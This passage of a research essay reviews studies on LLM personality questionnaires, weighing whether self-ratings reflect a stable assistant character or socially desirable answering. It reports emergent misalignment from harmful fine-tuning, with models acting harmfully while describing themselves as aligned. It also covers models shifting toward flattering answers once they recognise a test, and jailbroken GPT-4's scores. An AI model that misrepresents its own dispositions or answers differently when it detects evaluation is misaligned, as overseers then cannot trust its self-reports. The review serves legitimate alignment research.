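The persona selection model can accommodate these results, since it lets the context affect which Assistant appears. But Li and colleagues' measure predicts, before training, which questions will draw harmful answers, and the persona selection model makes no such prediction. Their result also matters for inventories, because if a trait spreads less to prompts unlike the training data, a character formed in ordinary conversations may show up only faintly when the model rates items from 1 to 5.

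### Can the theory be wrong?

Marks and colleagues accept that behavior very unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against their view, and they discuss some apparent cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. They trace this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model, like an actor with contradictory stage directions, has two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant: that it answers no to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and that it is knowledgeable.

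On the format reading, a bias toward "No" on one type of question is a habit. If that bias counts as a belief about the Assistant, as this reply claims, so can any other habit, and no experiment could favor one reading over the other. A fairer test would ask the same model the same questions while it plays other roles, such as a pirate or a tax adviser. If those characters also say no, the bias belongs to the question type. If only the default Assistant does, it is reasonable to call the bias part of its character.

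Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Defenders of a stable character reply that a character can't know more than its author. If a novelist believes that water boils at 50°C, the scientist in the novel may say so too. Researchers can check this explanation by testing whether the model makes the same mistake in every role. Some strings of near-gibberish also make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues treat these as bugs that disrupt the model's portrayal of the character, much as getting an author drunk would spoil a story.

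Each reply is plausible, but accepting them all means distinguishing what the model is "trying" to do from what it does. That makes the theory hard to test unless someone specifies in advance which failures count as bugs.

A commenter on *the persona selection model* made a broader version of this complaint. The commenter argued that if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had learned to play a careless programmer, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. The commenter wanted supporters to make surprising predictions beforehand.

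One author replied that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives everyone full access to a file. On this view, the important change is that malice becomes more common, even if it remains rare.

The invented numbers above partly support both views. The saboteur's share rose fifteenfold, but the careless coder ended up with 70 percent of the weight. The theory predicts the direction of the change in malice, but it can predict little about the size unless someone measures the likelihoods first. Harmless tastes are a harder case, because few people would have guessed that training a model to like out-of-tune recorder solos would make it act maliciously.

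The author also said that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the theory. A positive result can still be strong evidence for it if the effect was unlikely on every view. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 20 percent chance under the theory and a 1 percent chance under its rivals. Finding the effect would favor the theory by 20 to 1, while not finding it would favor the rivals by only about 1.2 to 1. However, nobody wrote down such numbers before the experiment.

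The commenter conceded that another result is harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to see how the opposite result could also have supported the theory.

Emergent misalignment also has rival explanations. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training both shifts the Assistant toward a darker persona and damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that other accounts don't involve personas.

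### From a character to a Likert answer

The fourth premise is the weakest. Even if the Assistant has stable traits that guide its behavior, its answer to "I see myself as someone who is considerate and kind" might not come from those traits.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

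| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, risky financial or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The persona selection model easily explains the first row, because a malicious character would describe itself as malicious. It doesn't explain why the other three models behaved harmfully and still identified with the aligned system every time. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training strengthens the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting the traits behind self-description. But if different traits produce the two, the self-description doesn't measure the behavior. These three models look more like the job applicant from the previous section, because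 their flattering self-image stayed the same when their behavior changed.

The type of question also mattered. When the same three models rated themselves in other formats, including a Likert scale, their combined score moved partway toward misaligned, to between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.04.

Inventory answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with any particular trait. Costa and Vicente gave GPT-4o the Big Five Inventory while it played 100 personas. It chose 1 or 5, the ends of the scale, for 29.8 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 27.1 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, and 60.4 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. The increase after insecure code occurred across the personas and would make any one persona's traits look more extreme.

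Some evidence suggests that training on questionnaire answers can change a model's other conduct. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, using as few as 36 questionnaire items. The models' responses then shifted on other measures, including moral dilemmas. But this shows only that training on answers can affect conduct, and the fourth premise requires that a model's character shapes its answers.

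A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to testing the fourth premise. The researchers fine-tuned a model on stories in which a character's body language suggests a dislike of spreadsheets, although the character never says so and gives good advice about them. The model then became less likely to choose spreadsheet work over emotional support, so a trait that appeared only in narration had affected the model's explicit statement of preference. The same design could test the premise directly by training the model on stories about kind or anxious characters and then giving it an inventory instead of a choice between tasks.

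## The case for socially desirable answering

On the self-presentation reading, a model rates itself as kind because "kind" is the approved answer. If so, its profile should become more flattering when it can tell that it is taking a personality test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by changing how much of the test the model could see at once.

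### One question or twenty

They gave models a 100-item Big Five inventory with a five-point scale, in batches of one to 20 items. Each batch went into a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't see the earlier ones. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on the batch size, and every trait moved in the direction people approve of:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
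|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the average to about the 88th percentile.

All eight models shifted toward the approved answers, but by very different amounts. These figures compare one item at a time with ten, which is why GPT-4's is a little lower than above:

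| Model | Average change in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.12 | 0.18 |

When given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Salecha and colleagues see a link between recognition and the size of the shift toward socially desirable answers, but the link is loose. If the Claude 3 figure covers Haiku, then Haiku nearly always recognized the test and still shifted less than GPT-3.5, which recognized it less than half the time. This is compatible with the self-presentation reading, since a respondent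 can notice a test and not care much about looking good.

A more direct check was to tell GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then give it a single item. This moved its answers about as far as showing it five items at once, so a longer prompt can't be the whole cause. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

Only reversing the items reduced the shift much. When the researchers used negations to make every item reverse-keyed, GPT-4's shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38. Acquiescence doesn't explain this well. If larger batches simply made GPT-4 agree more, the shift should have been largest with only forward items, smallest with only reversed items, and in between with the original mixture. But with only forward items the shift was 0.76, slightly less than with the original mixture. Negated wording seems to weaken the effect,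 perhaps because models handle "not" less reliably, though that is a guess.

### Flattery, or a character coming into view

Salecha and colleagues call the shift a bias, which assumes that the single-item answers are closer to the truth. Their experiments don't establish this. They also don't establish that post-training causes the shift, which must be true if the shift is to explain what post-training does.

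The study included no pure base model. The nearest was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that models had seen such behavior in their training data and that training on human feedback had then reinforced it. He added that nobody had taught them to answer a personality survey this way. Salecha said it was hard to attribute the effect to one phase of training. The results for Llama 2 Chat support that caution. It had extensive preference training but shifted the least, so preference training doesn't always produce a large effect.

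The single-item answers are a bigger problem. GPT-4's averages ran from 2.87 to 3.64, close to the neutral 3, and Meyer and colleagues also found trait estimates near the midpoint when they gave 56 post-trained models each item in a fresh context. But neutral answers aren't necessarily honest, since a model that sees only "worry about things" and a scale may pick the middle because nothing suggests it has a personality to report. Twenty such items make the task clear, and the model may then describe the assistant character it plays everywhere else, which could really be calm and kind.

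The single-item check doesn't exclude the possibility that a long questionnaire draws out a character. The prompt "You are completing a personality survey" implies both that someone is assessing the model and that it should answer as someone with a personality. Neutrally worded items would be more informative. Answers to them should also move away from the middle if a long questionnaire draws out a character, but if it prompts flattery, only answers to items with an approved answer should move.

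It also helps to use a questionnaire on which the answers to items asked alone aren't near the middle of the scale. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, repeated the basic design with four health questionnaires and four newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. Each model answered as "a random member of the public", 100 times seeing one item at a time and 100 times seeing the whole questionnaire. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw the whole questionnaire.

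| Questionnaire | Items alone (range of model means) | Whole questionnaire | Published population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 0–21 | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression, 0–27 | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol, GPT-4o models, 0–40 | 2.5–3.0 | 2.7–5.2 | 3.8 |
| Alcohol, o1 models, 0–40 | 11.7–13.1 | 7.2–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle, up to 100 | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

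The alcohol scores show that models don't always choose the middle of the scale when an item is presented alone. O'Malley considers flattery the simplest explanation of the overall pattern, but stresses that the study design can't separate flattery from other effects of a longer prompt.

The shifts may have another explanation. All 14 significant ones moved the model closer to the population average (last column), and the model's task was to imitate a random member of the public. A model that did this better with more context would produce much the same results without favouring socially desirable answers. The clearest exception fits neither explanation. When GPT-4o mini was shown the whole questionnaire, it reported more drinking and went from 1.4 points below the average to 1.3 above it. O'Malley advises against close comparison with the population figures because they come from particular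 samples (Germans, for anxiety and depression), but this comparison depends only on the rough direction of the shifts.

This explanation works less well for GPT-4's personality scores. With 20 items in view, GPT-4 scored on the socially desirable side of the human average on all five traits, if we use human norms from a different inventory, the BFI. Those norms appear in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each. GPT-5 was still on the desirable side for four traits. It scored 4.69 for openness (human average 3.98), 4.69 for conscientiousness (3.55), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04).

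Extraversion was the exception. GPT-5 scored 3.10, just below the human score of 3.18, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 3.78. A model that gave socially desirable answers on every trait should score high on this one too. GPT-5 could have a more specific character, or it could have learned a more specific version of how an assistant should sound. Its scores don't distinguish between the two. Because they come from a single way of giving the test, they also can't show whether GPT-5 still changes its answers when it recognizes a test.

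### Asked to make a good impression

Psychologists who study faking often have people complete a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to impress. Okada and colleagues did this with nine post-trained models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, each playing 50 invented personas. They told the model to present itself as it really was in one prompt and to make "a really good impression" in the other. They announced a personality questionnaire in both prompts, so the experiment varied the motive and kept recognition of the test constant, whereas Salecha and colleagues varied how easily a model could recognize the test.

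For each persona, the researchers estimated a score on every trait under both instructions and took the difference:

Δ = score when faking − score when honest

They then turned the 50 differences for a trait into one effect size:

*d* = *g* × (mean of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ)

Here *g* is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits, so a positive *d* always means a move toward the socially desirable end. In an invented example where agreeableness rises by 0.6 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, *d* is 1.5. The average change is divided by the standard deviation of the changes, not the standard deviation between people. If every persona rose by almost exactly 0.1, *d* would be enormous even though the change was tiny. These values are therefore not comparable to GPT-4's 1.2 human standard deviations.

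The models answered in two formats, ordinary ratings and matched forced choice, where two equally desirable statements compete. To build the pairs, the researchers took a 100-item inventory and dropped two items about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement's desirability 30 times, and an optimization program selected 30 pairs under these constraints:

- The statements in a pair measure different traits, and no statement appears twice.
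- Each trait appears 12 times, and each combination of two traits three times.
- Between 40 and 60 percent of the pairs combine a forward item with a reversed one.

Among the selections that met these constraints, the program searched for the one with the smallest gap in its worst-matched pair, and then minimized the sum of the squared gaps. One resulting pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00 out of 9. Another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", rated 1.00 and 1.02.

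Nine models and five traits give 45 effect sizes. All 45 showed a significant shift toward the approved end with ratings, but only four did with forced choice. Every model's average shift was smaller with forced choice, typically falling from above 0.5 to below it.

The drop from 45 to four somewhat overstates the improvement. Forced choice gave the researchers 30 answers per questionnaire instead of the 60 that ratings gave, so its scores are less precise and a real shift is harder to detect. It also recovered the personas' assigned traits less well, although the correlations mostly stayed at 0.5 or higher. They would have been far lower if forced choice had hidden the faking only by making every difference harder to detect. Two of the models that answered the questionnaire also supplied the desirability ratings, which could have biased the matching toward what those models rate as desirable.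 But in a separate check on 100 adjectives, each of these two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

This experiment shows that post-trained models can fake a rating scale when told to, and that matched pairs make this much harder. But an honest person can also fake on request. On the self-presentation reading, models fake by default, and testing that requires an experiment in which they are not told to fake.

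In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, the Dark Triad items from the scenario benchmark TRAIT, about 1,000 per trait. In the baseline, they told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In other conditions, they told it that it was a candidate for a job at a psychological treatment center, or that a court was reviewing its readiness for release. These prompts implied that a good impression would help, but gave no instructions on how to answer.

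In the job setting, all seven models scored lower on psychopathy, and most also scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. The court setting had a weaker and less consistent effect, and two models scored higher on psychopathy.

The researchers also tried settings in which a darker profile might help, such as a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees. Most models then raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores, though less consistently. When a prompt explicitly told them to appear ruthless, most models raised these two scores by more than 70 percentage points, so instructions can evidently produce much more faking than hints do. Popa and colleagues didn't test an equally explicit prompt for faking good, so we don't know how large the difference would be there.

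The hints may have changed the role the model was playing without making it seek approval. TRAIT's questions are about what to do in a situation, and a candidate for a caring job may choose kinder actions because the job calls for them. Someone hired to restructure a company may choose harsher ones for the same reason. An experiment could separate a change of role from approval-seeking by keeping the job the same and varying only whether anyone will read the answers.

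### Hiding what an item measures

An experimenter can also keep the prompt the same and make it harder to tell what the items measure. Song and colleagues first tested how easily models can tell this from the usual items. They showed seven models an item with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.83 for the BFI and 0.69 for the 40-item values questionnaire. It was only 0.09 for replies to realistic user queries, which the researchers had linked to the same traits and values. However, those links come from correlations in human ratings, and a careful human reader might not see them in the text either.

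A person can recognize that "has a forgiving nature" is about kindness and still answer honestly. To test whether the models' answers depended on such obvious wording, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items from the two questionnaires as descriptions of concrete behavior. For example, "Does a thorough job" became "reads a document down to the last page before signing off on it".

They then measured consistency as before, by the share of variation in item scores that the intended traits or values explain. They gave the items to eight post-trained models, and separately to four base models and their post-trained versions. The eight models wrote their answers, while the researchers used probabilities for the four pairs, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the next two.

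| Models | BFI, original | BFI, reworded | Values, original | Values, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight post-trained models | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| Four base models | 0.379 | 0.192 | 0.417 | 0.453 |
| Their post-trained versions | 0.361 | 0.163 | 0.613 | 0.447 |
| Expected by chance | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

Rewording the BFI cut consistency in half, and all eight models became less consistent. On the values questionnaire, the drop was smaller, occurred in five of the eight models, and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078).

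In the matched pairs, the role of post-training differs between the questionnaires. On the values questionnaire, the gain in consistency from post-training disappeared with the new wording, as expected if post-training teaches a model to respond to obvious cues. Post-training improved consistency less on the reworded items in all four pairs, which gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value the test can produce with four pairs. On the BFI, however, rewording cut consistency about as much in the base models as in their post-trained versions, so personality answers already depended on obvious wording before post-training.

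The results in the table also don't directly test the self-presentation reading, which predicts that scores for kindness and calm will drop when the wording hides the approved answer. They measure only how consistent the answers are across items. The order of the traits partly survived the rewording, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 on the BFI and 0.72 on the values questionnaire. That could reflect a stable character, but it could also reflect remaining recognition, since the new wording only reduced F1 on the BFI from 0.85 to 0.68.

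The rewriting may also have harmed the scales in a simpler way. A chatbot can plausibly call itself relaxed, but it's less clear how it should rate "sleeps soundly the night before a big exam or presentation" or "hunts for keys, chargers, and paperwork nearly every morning". Models could answer such items erratically because the items don't apply to them. Concrete items are also narrower, since a forgiving person may still skip coffee with a friend who let them down. Giving the new items to people would show how much the rewriting reduces consistency when the items do apply to the respondents.

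Disguising a question may not even work on models as it does on people. Sociologists often measure prejudice with vignettes, short descriptions of a person in which nationality, gender, job and other details vary together. Respondents judge the whole person, so they are less likely to notice that the survey is about, say, nationality. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues gave four such surveys to roughly 500 people each and to five base and six post-trained models. When asked how close they could imagine being to someone, people rated Muslims as more distant. Some models did the reverse, rating people from Syria as significantly closer than people from Poland or Ukraine.

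Weeber and colleagues found that these socially desirable answers were particularly strong in post-trained models, and for gender and race, which bias tests often cover. They suspect that explicitly mentioning a marginalized group triggers answers learned in post-training, however much other detail surrounds the mention. These answers are favorable judgments of other people rather than flattering self-descriptions, and a character that values fairness might give them sincerely. But the models showed negative biases on tasks that measured bias less openly, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent commitment to fairness. The comparison with base models is less reliable because base models often gave no valid rating. Many listed several options or wrote text that the researchers couldn't convert into a number.

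## What base models and jailbroken models answer

The self-presentation reading is right only if the base model has a varied personality for post-training to hide. Researchers can look for that personality in the answers of base models, or in those of post-trained models after a jailbreak has bypassed their safety training.

### Base models and the census

Older base models contain little for post-training to hide. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, on sex, health insurance, income and similar facts, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter.

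People's answers are spread out on some questions and bunched together on others. The census finds nearly as many men as women, but most people answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But how evenly a base model spread its probability across the answers depended mostly on its size and hardly at all on the question.

The models responded to the order and labels of the options more than to their meaning, and they chose the letter A especially often. To cancel this out, the researchers rearranged the options many times and averaged the results. If a model gives option A a probability of 80 percent whatever A stands for, "yes" gets 80 percent when it comes first and 20 percent when it comes second, which averages to 50. After averaging, every base model was close to an even split, whatever the question.

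The split here is even because the content of the options has almost no effect on the answers, though it can look like the result of a divided population. A model that imitated Americans well would still have answered "No" to the question about giving birth.

Post-training made the answers depend more on the question. It left the preference for A about as strong as before, and it didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, yet on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were no nearer to the census than to an even split. In this experiment, the answers barely depended on the question before post-training, so it is hard to describe post-training as covering up a varied personality.

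Census questions are a poor test of personality, though, and many of these models were too small to handle lettered options well. The four newer base models that Song and colleagues tested answered the BFI far more consistently than chance, even after averaging over the order of the scale, so some base models do respond to the meaning of personality items.

### Base models as predictors of people

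Base models look much richer when the task is to predict what a person will do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did. The model has to predict each response from what came before it.

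In one experiment, participants judged whether strings of letters were English words. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk", then wrongly rejected "seaplane". A model does well on this test if it gives high probability to the participant's actual answers, including the mistakes.

Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. It also grew with each generation of Qwen's instruction-following models:

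| Generation | Gap between base and post-trained model, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, but nearly all are in the same direction, and the gap widened while the base models got better at predicting people.

Post-trained models might score worse only because their probabilities are too extreme. The score is a penalty, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each person's actual choice. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the left-hand option. A base model that gives that option a probability of 60 percent has a penalty of 0.67, while a post-trained model that gives it 90 percent has a penalty of 0.98. Yet both models rate the left-hand option as more likely, so both predict 60 percent of the choices correctly.

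Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered accuracy, the share of correct guesses, in the experiments with a fixed set of choices. Overconfidence alone would raise the penalty without lowering accuracy, so post-training must also change which response the model rates as most likely.

It is less clear that this has anything to do with personality. The gap was largest for reasoning and language tasks, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning. A model that no longer predicts that people will fall for a logical trap may still be as irritable or gloomy as before.

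Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on a smaller collection of such transcripts, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than the original model on tasks outside its training data. The effect seems to depend on what the training rewards.

If a base model contains a crowd of distinct people, a description of the participant should help it predict that person's responses. Binz and colleagues added the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, but the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations for both base and post-trained models. This doesn't rule out a crowd, because the earlier responses in a transcript may already contain most of the information the model can use. But predicting people well in general is not evidence that the model can imitate particular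 individuals.

### Noise, many speakers or one hidden self

"Variability" can mean several things here, and only some of them give a mask anything to hide. A base model's answers may vary because of noise, because it imitates a different speaker each time, or because noise surrounds the steady answers of a single underlying self. Asking two opposite items in the same conversation would help to tell these apart. In this invented example, three base models rate "is talkative" and then "tends to be quiet" in three separate conversations:

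| Conversation | Noise | Many speakers | One self |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, then 5 | 5, then 1 | 2, then 4 |
| Second | 1, then 1 | 2, then 4 | 2, then 4 |
| Third | 3, then 4 | 4, then 2 | 2, then 5 |

The noisy model contradicts itself within a conversation. The model with many speakers gives two consistent answers in each conversation, but answers as a different person each time. The model with one self answers consistently, as the same person, in every conversation.

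Han and colleagues found a lower spread after post-training, which fits a loss of noise or a loss of speakers equally well. If post-training only removed noise, it did not hide a personality. If it reduced many speakers to one, it did roughly what the persona selection model describes, which would favor the character reading. The usual mask metaphor requires a true personality underneath, as in the last column, but the results for base models so far look like some mixture of noise and many speakers.

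Costa and Vicente's measures could be adapted to test whether a base model produces many speakers. They gave fine-tuned assistants 100 personas and a 30-item questionnaire about moral values, and asked each persona each item ten times. One measure is how much the average answers differ between personas, and the other is how much one persona's answers to the same item vary across attempts. With a base model, a researcher could write conversation openings that each imply a speaker, then ask the same questions repeatedly after each one. Large differences between openings, with little variation after each one, would indicate many speakers.

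### GPT-4 after a jailbreak

Arguments for a hidden self rely more on jailbroken models. In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave 13 psychological scales to five post-trained models. They then gave the scales to a jailbroken GPT-4 to "test the intrinsic natures of LLMs", and concluded that the jailbroken model was closer to human behavior.

The table shows averages over ten runs for the Big Five and four other scores. The lie scale counts answers that claim implausibly good behavior, such as yes to "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" The human figures come from earlier studies, with a different sample for each questionnaire. For the Big Five, the sample was 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 in three Chinese provinces. The last column is a calculation explained below, not a result from the paper.

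| Scale and range | GPT-4 | Jailbroken GPT-4 | Human sample | GPT-4 with 45% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, 1–5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Conscientiousness, 1–5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Extraversion, 1–5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Agreeableness, 1–5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Neuroticism, 1–5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Lie scale, 0–21 | 18.0 | 17.5 | about 7 | 14.6 |
| Narcissism, 1–9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
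| Machiavellianism, 1–9 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Psychopathy, 1–9 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Four of the Big Five scores moved closer to the human average. Conscientiousness fell from 4.7 to 3.9 and agreeableness from 4.8 to 3.9, both large changes compared with the variation between runs. Openness changed little by the same standard.

However, the human averages are nearer the middle of the scale than GPT-4's, so anything that moved GPT-4's scores toward the middle would also make them look more human. Random answers would do this, because they average 3 on a five-point scale, with or without reversed items. A model that answered as GPT-4 normally does 55 percent of the time and at random otherwise would score within 0.1 of the jailbroken model's actual scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

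The jailbroken model's answers also seemed flatter when Huang and colleagues asked about interest in different kinds of work, grouped into eight broad areas. GPT-4's averages for these areas ranged from 2.9 to 4.1, while the jailbroken model's ranged only from 3.2 to 3.5. If jailbreaking had uncovered a personality, the model should presumably like some kinds of work more than others.

Random answering doesn't explain all the results, though. It would have lowered the lie scale score to about 14.6, but the actual score barely moved. It also can't easily account for the psychopathy score, which rose far more than the calculation predicts.

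Those two scores also fit the mask explanation poorly. If GPT-4 normally exaggerates its virtues and the jailbreak stops it, the change should be clearest on the lie scale, which measures claims to be implausibly good. But the jailbroken model still scored more than twice the human level. A model may be honest when it denies common human failings that it has had no chance to commit. In that case a high score wouldn't indicate self-flattery, but it also couldn't show that a jailbreak had removed any.

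The jailbreak raised the psychopathy score from 1.2 to 4.7, above the human average of 2.5, so "more human" is a poor description of the change. ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models scored between 3.8 and 4.1 on the same scale without a jailbreak, so the high score isn't necessarily a sign of something sinister.

Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-4's own base model, which would have been the most useful comparison. If post-training masks how the base model answers, jailbroken GPT-4 should answer like it. The average answers of a group of young people in China can't substitute for the base model's.

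### Models as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) tried a gentler way to get past models' usual answers, casting ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The models were first asked open questions from a list meant for human clients, then given standard questionnaires. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings to report.

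The other models produced stories of distress in which pretraining was a chaotic childhood and fine-tuning was punishment. Gemini used the phrase "algorithmic scar tissue". The therapist had offered only reassurance and follow-up questions, not stories like these.

The researchers gave each questionnaire both one item at a time and as a whole. These are the scores for general anxiety, where 10 is the usual threshold for moderate anxiety in people and 15 for severe, and for worry:

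| Model | Anxiety (0–21), single items | Anxiety, whole test | Worry (16–80), single items | Worry, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

ChatGPT and Grok Expert dropped to the healthiest possible scores when they saw the whole test, and both model families often named the test they were taking. The drop agrees with the findings of Salecha and colleagues and of O'Malley. Gemini often recognized the questionnaires too, but it reported more anxiety when it saw all the items together, so recognizing a test evidently doesn't always lead to flattering answers. Each figure is a single score, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but Gemini Fast's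 rise from 7 to 16 is hard to explain that way.

A later experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence for this. In 100 new sessions, the researchers varied the therapist's manner and always gave the anxiety questionnaire one item at a time. The models correctly named the questionnaire in every session.

| Therapist's manner | Average anxiety score | Sessions with a moderate or severe score |
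|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage with feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

One session in the last group produced no score because the model declined every item.

A therapy client is expected to have symptoms, so a model that plays the part well will report some, whether or not there is anything behind them. The high scores therefore need not be honest confessions, or the zeros concealment, even though people do tell a warm therapist things that they would keep from a stranger.

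Two other results favor the explanation that the models were playing a role over the explanation that they were confessing real distress. In an experiment that varied warmth separately from the therapy setting, the setting increased talk of training, constraint, shame and related themes, but warmth didn't. Gemini expressed far fewer of these themes to a warm interviewer than to a neutral one. The second result comes from the original therapy sessions. A model with a real anxious self should score high on both worry and neuroticism, but all three model families scored comparatively low on neuroticism in a Big Five inventory, even though Gemini scored near the maximum on the worry questionnaire in the same role.

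Khadangi and colleagues disagree that this is only a role. They argue that it is a stable pattern, which they call an "alignment conflict schema", and leave open whether the models experience anything. Their best evidence is that the themes don't depend on a long conversation. The models expressed the themes almost as often overall when each question went into a fresh chat, and their first answers contained 2.33 themes on average whether or not the conversation continued. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist, and persisted after the model was told that its account was wrong.

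The list of themes is broad, however. It includes shame and fear of replacement, but also mentions of training and of limits on what the model may do. Language models do go through training and work under restrictions, so it would be odd if these never came up. When the researchers told the models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotion, none of the 175 answers mentioned shame, while 99 percent mentioned limits or constraints. The models report these facts consistently across settings, but most of the suffering appears only in some of them. This seems to fit an assistant with consistent knowledge of its own history better than one with hidden distress.

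### Removing a mask or supplying a character

A jailbreak may give the model a new character rather than reveal an existing one. According to the persona selection model, a language model infers who is speaking from everything in the conversation. A model that has just broken its rules is continuing a text in which the speaker breaks rules, and such a person would probably score lower on agreeableness and higher on psychopathy. The inventory might then describe the new character quite accurately without revealing anything about the usual one.

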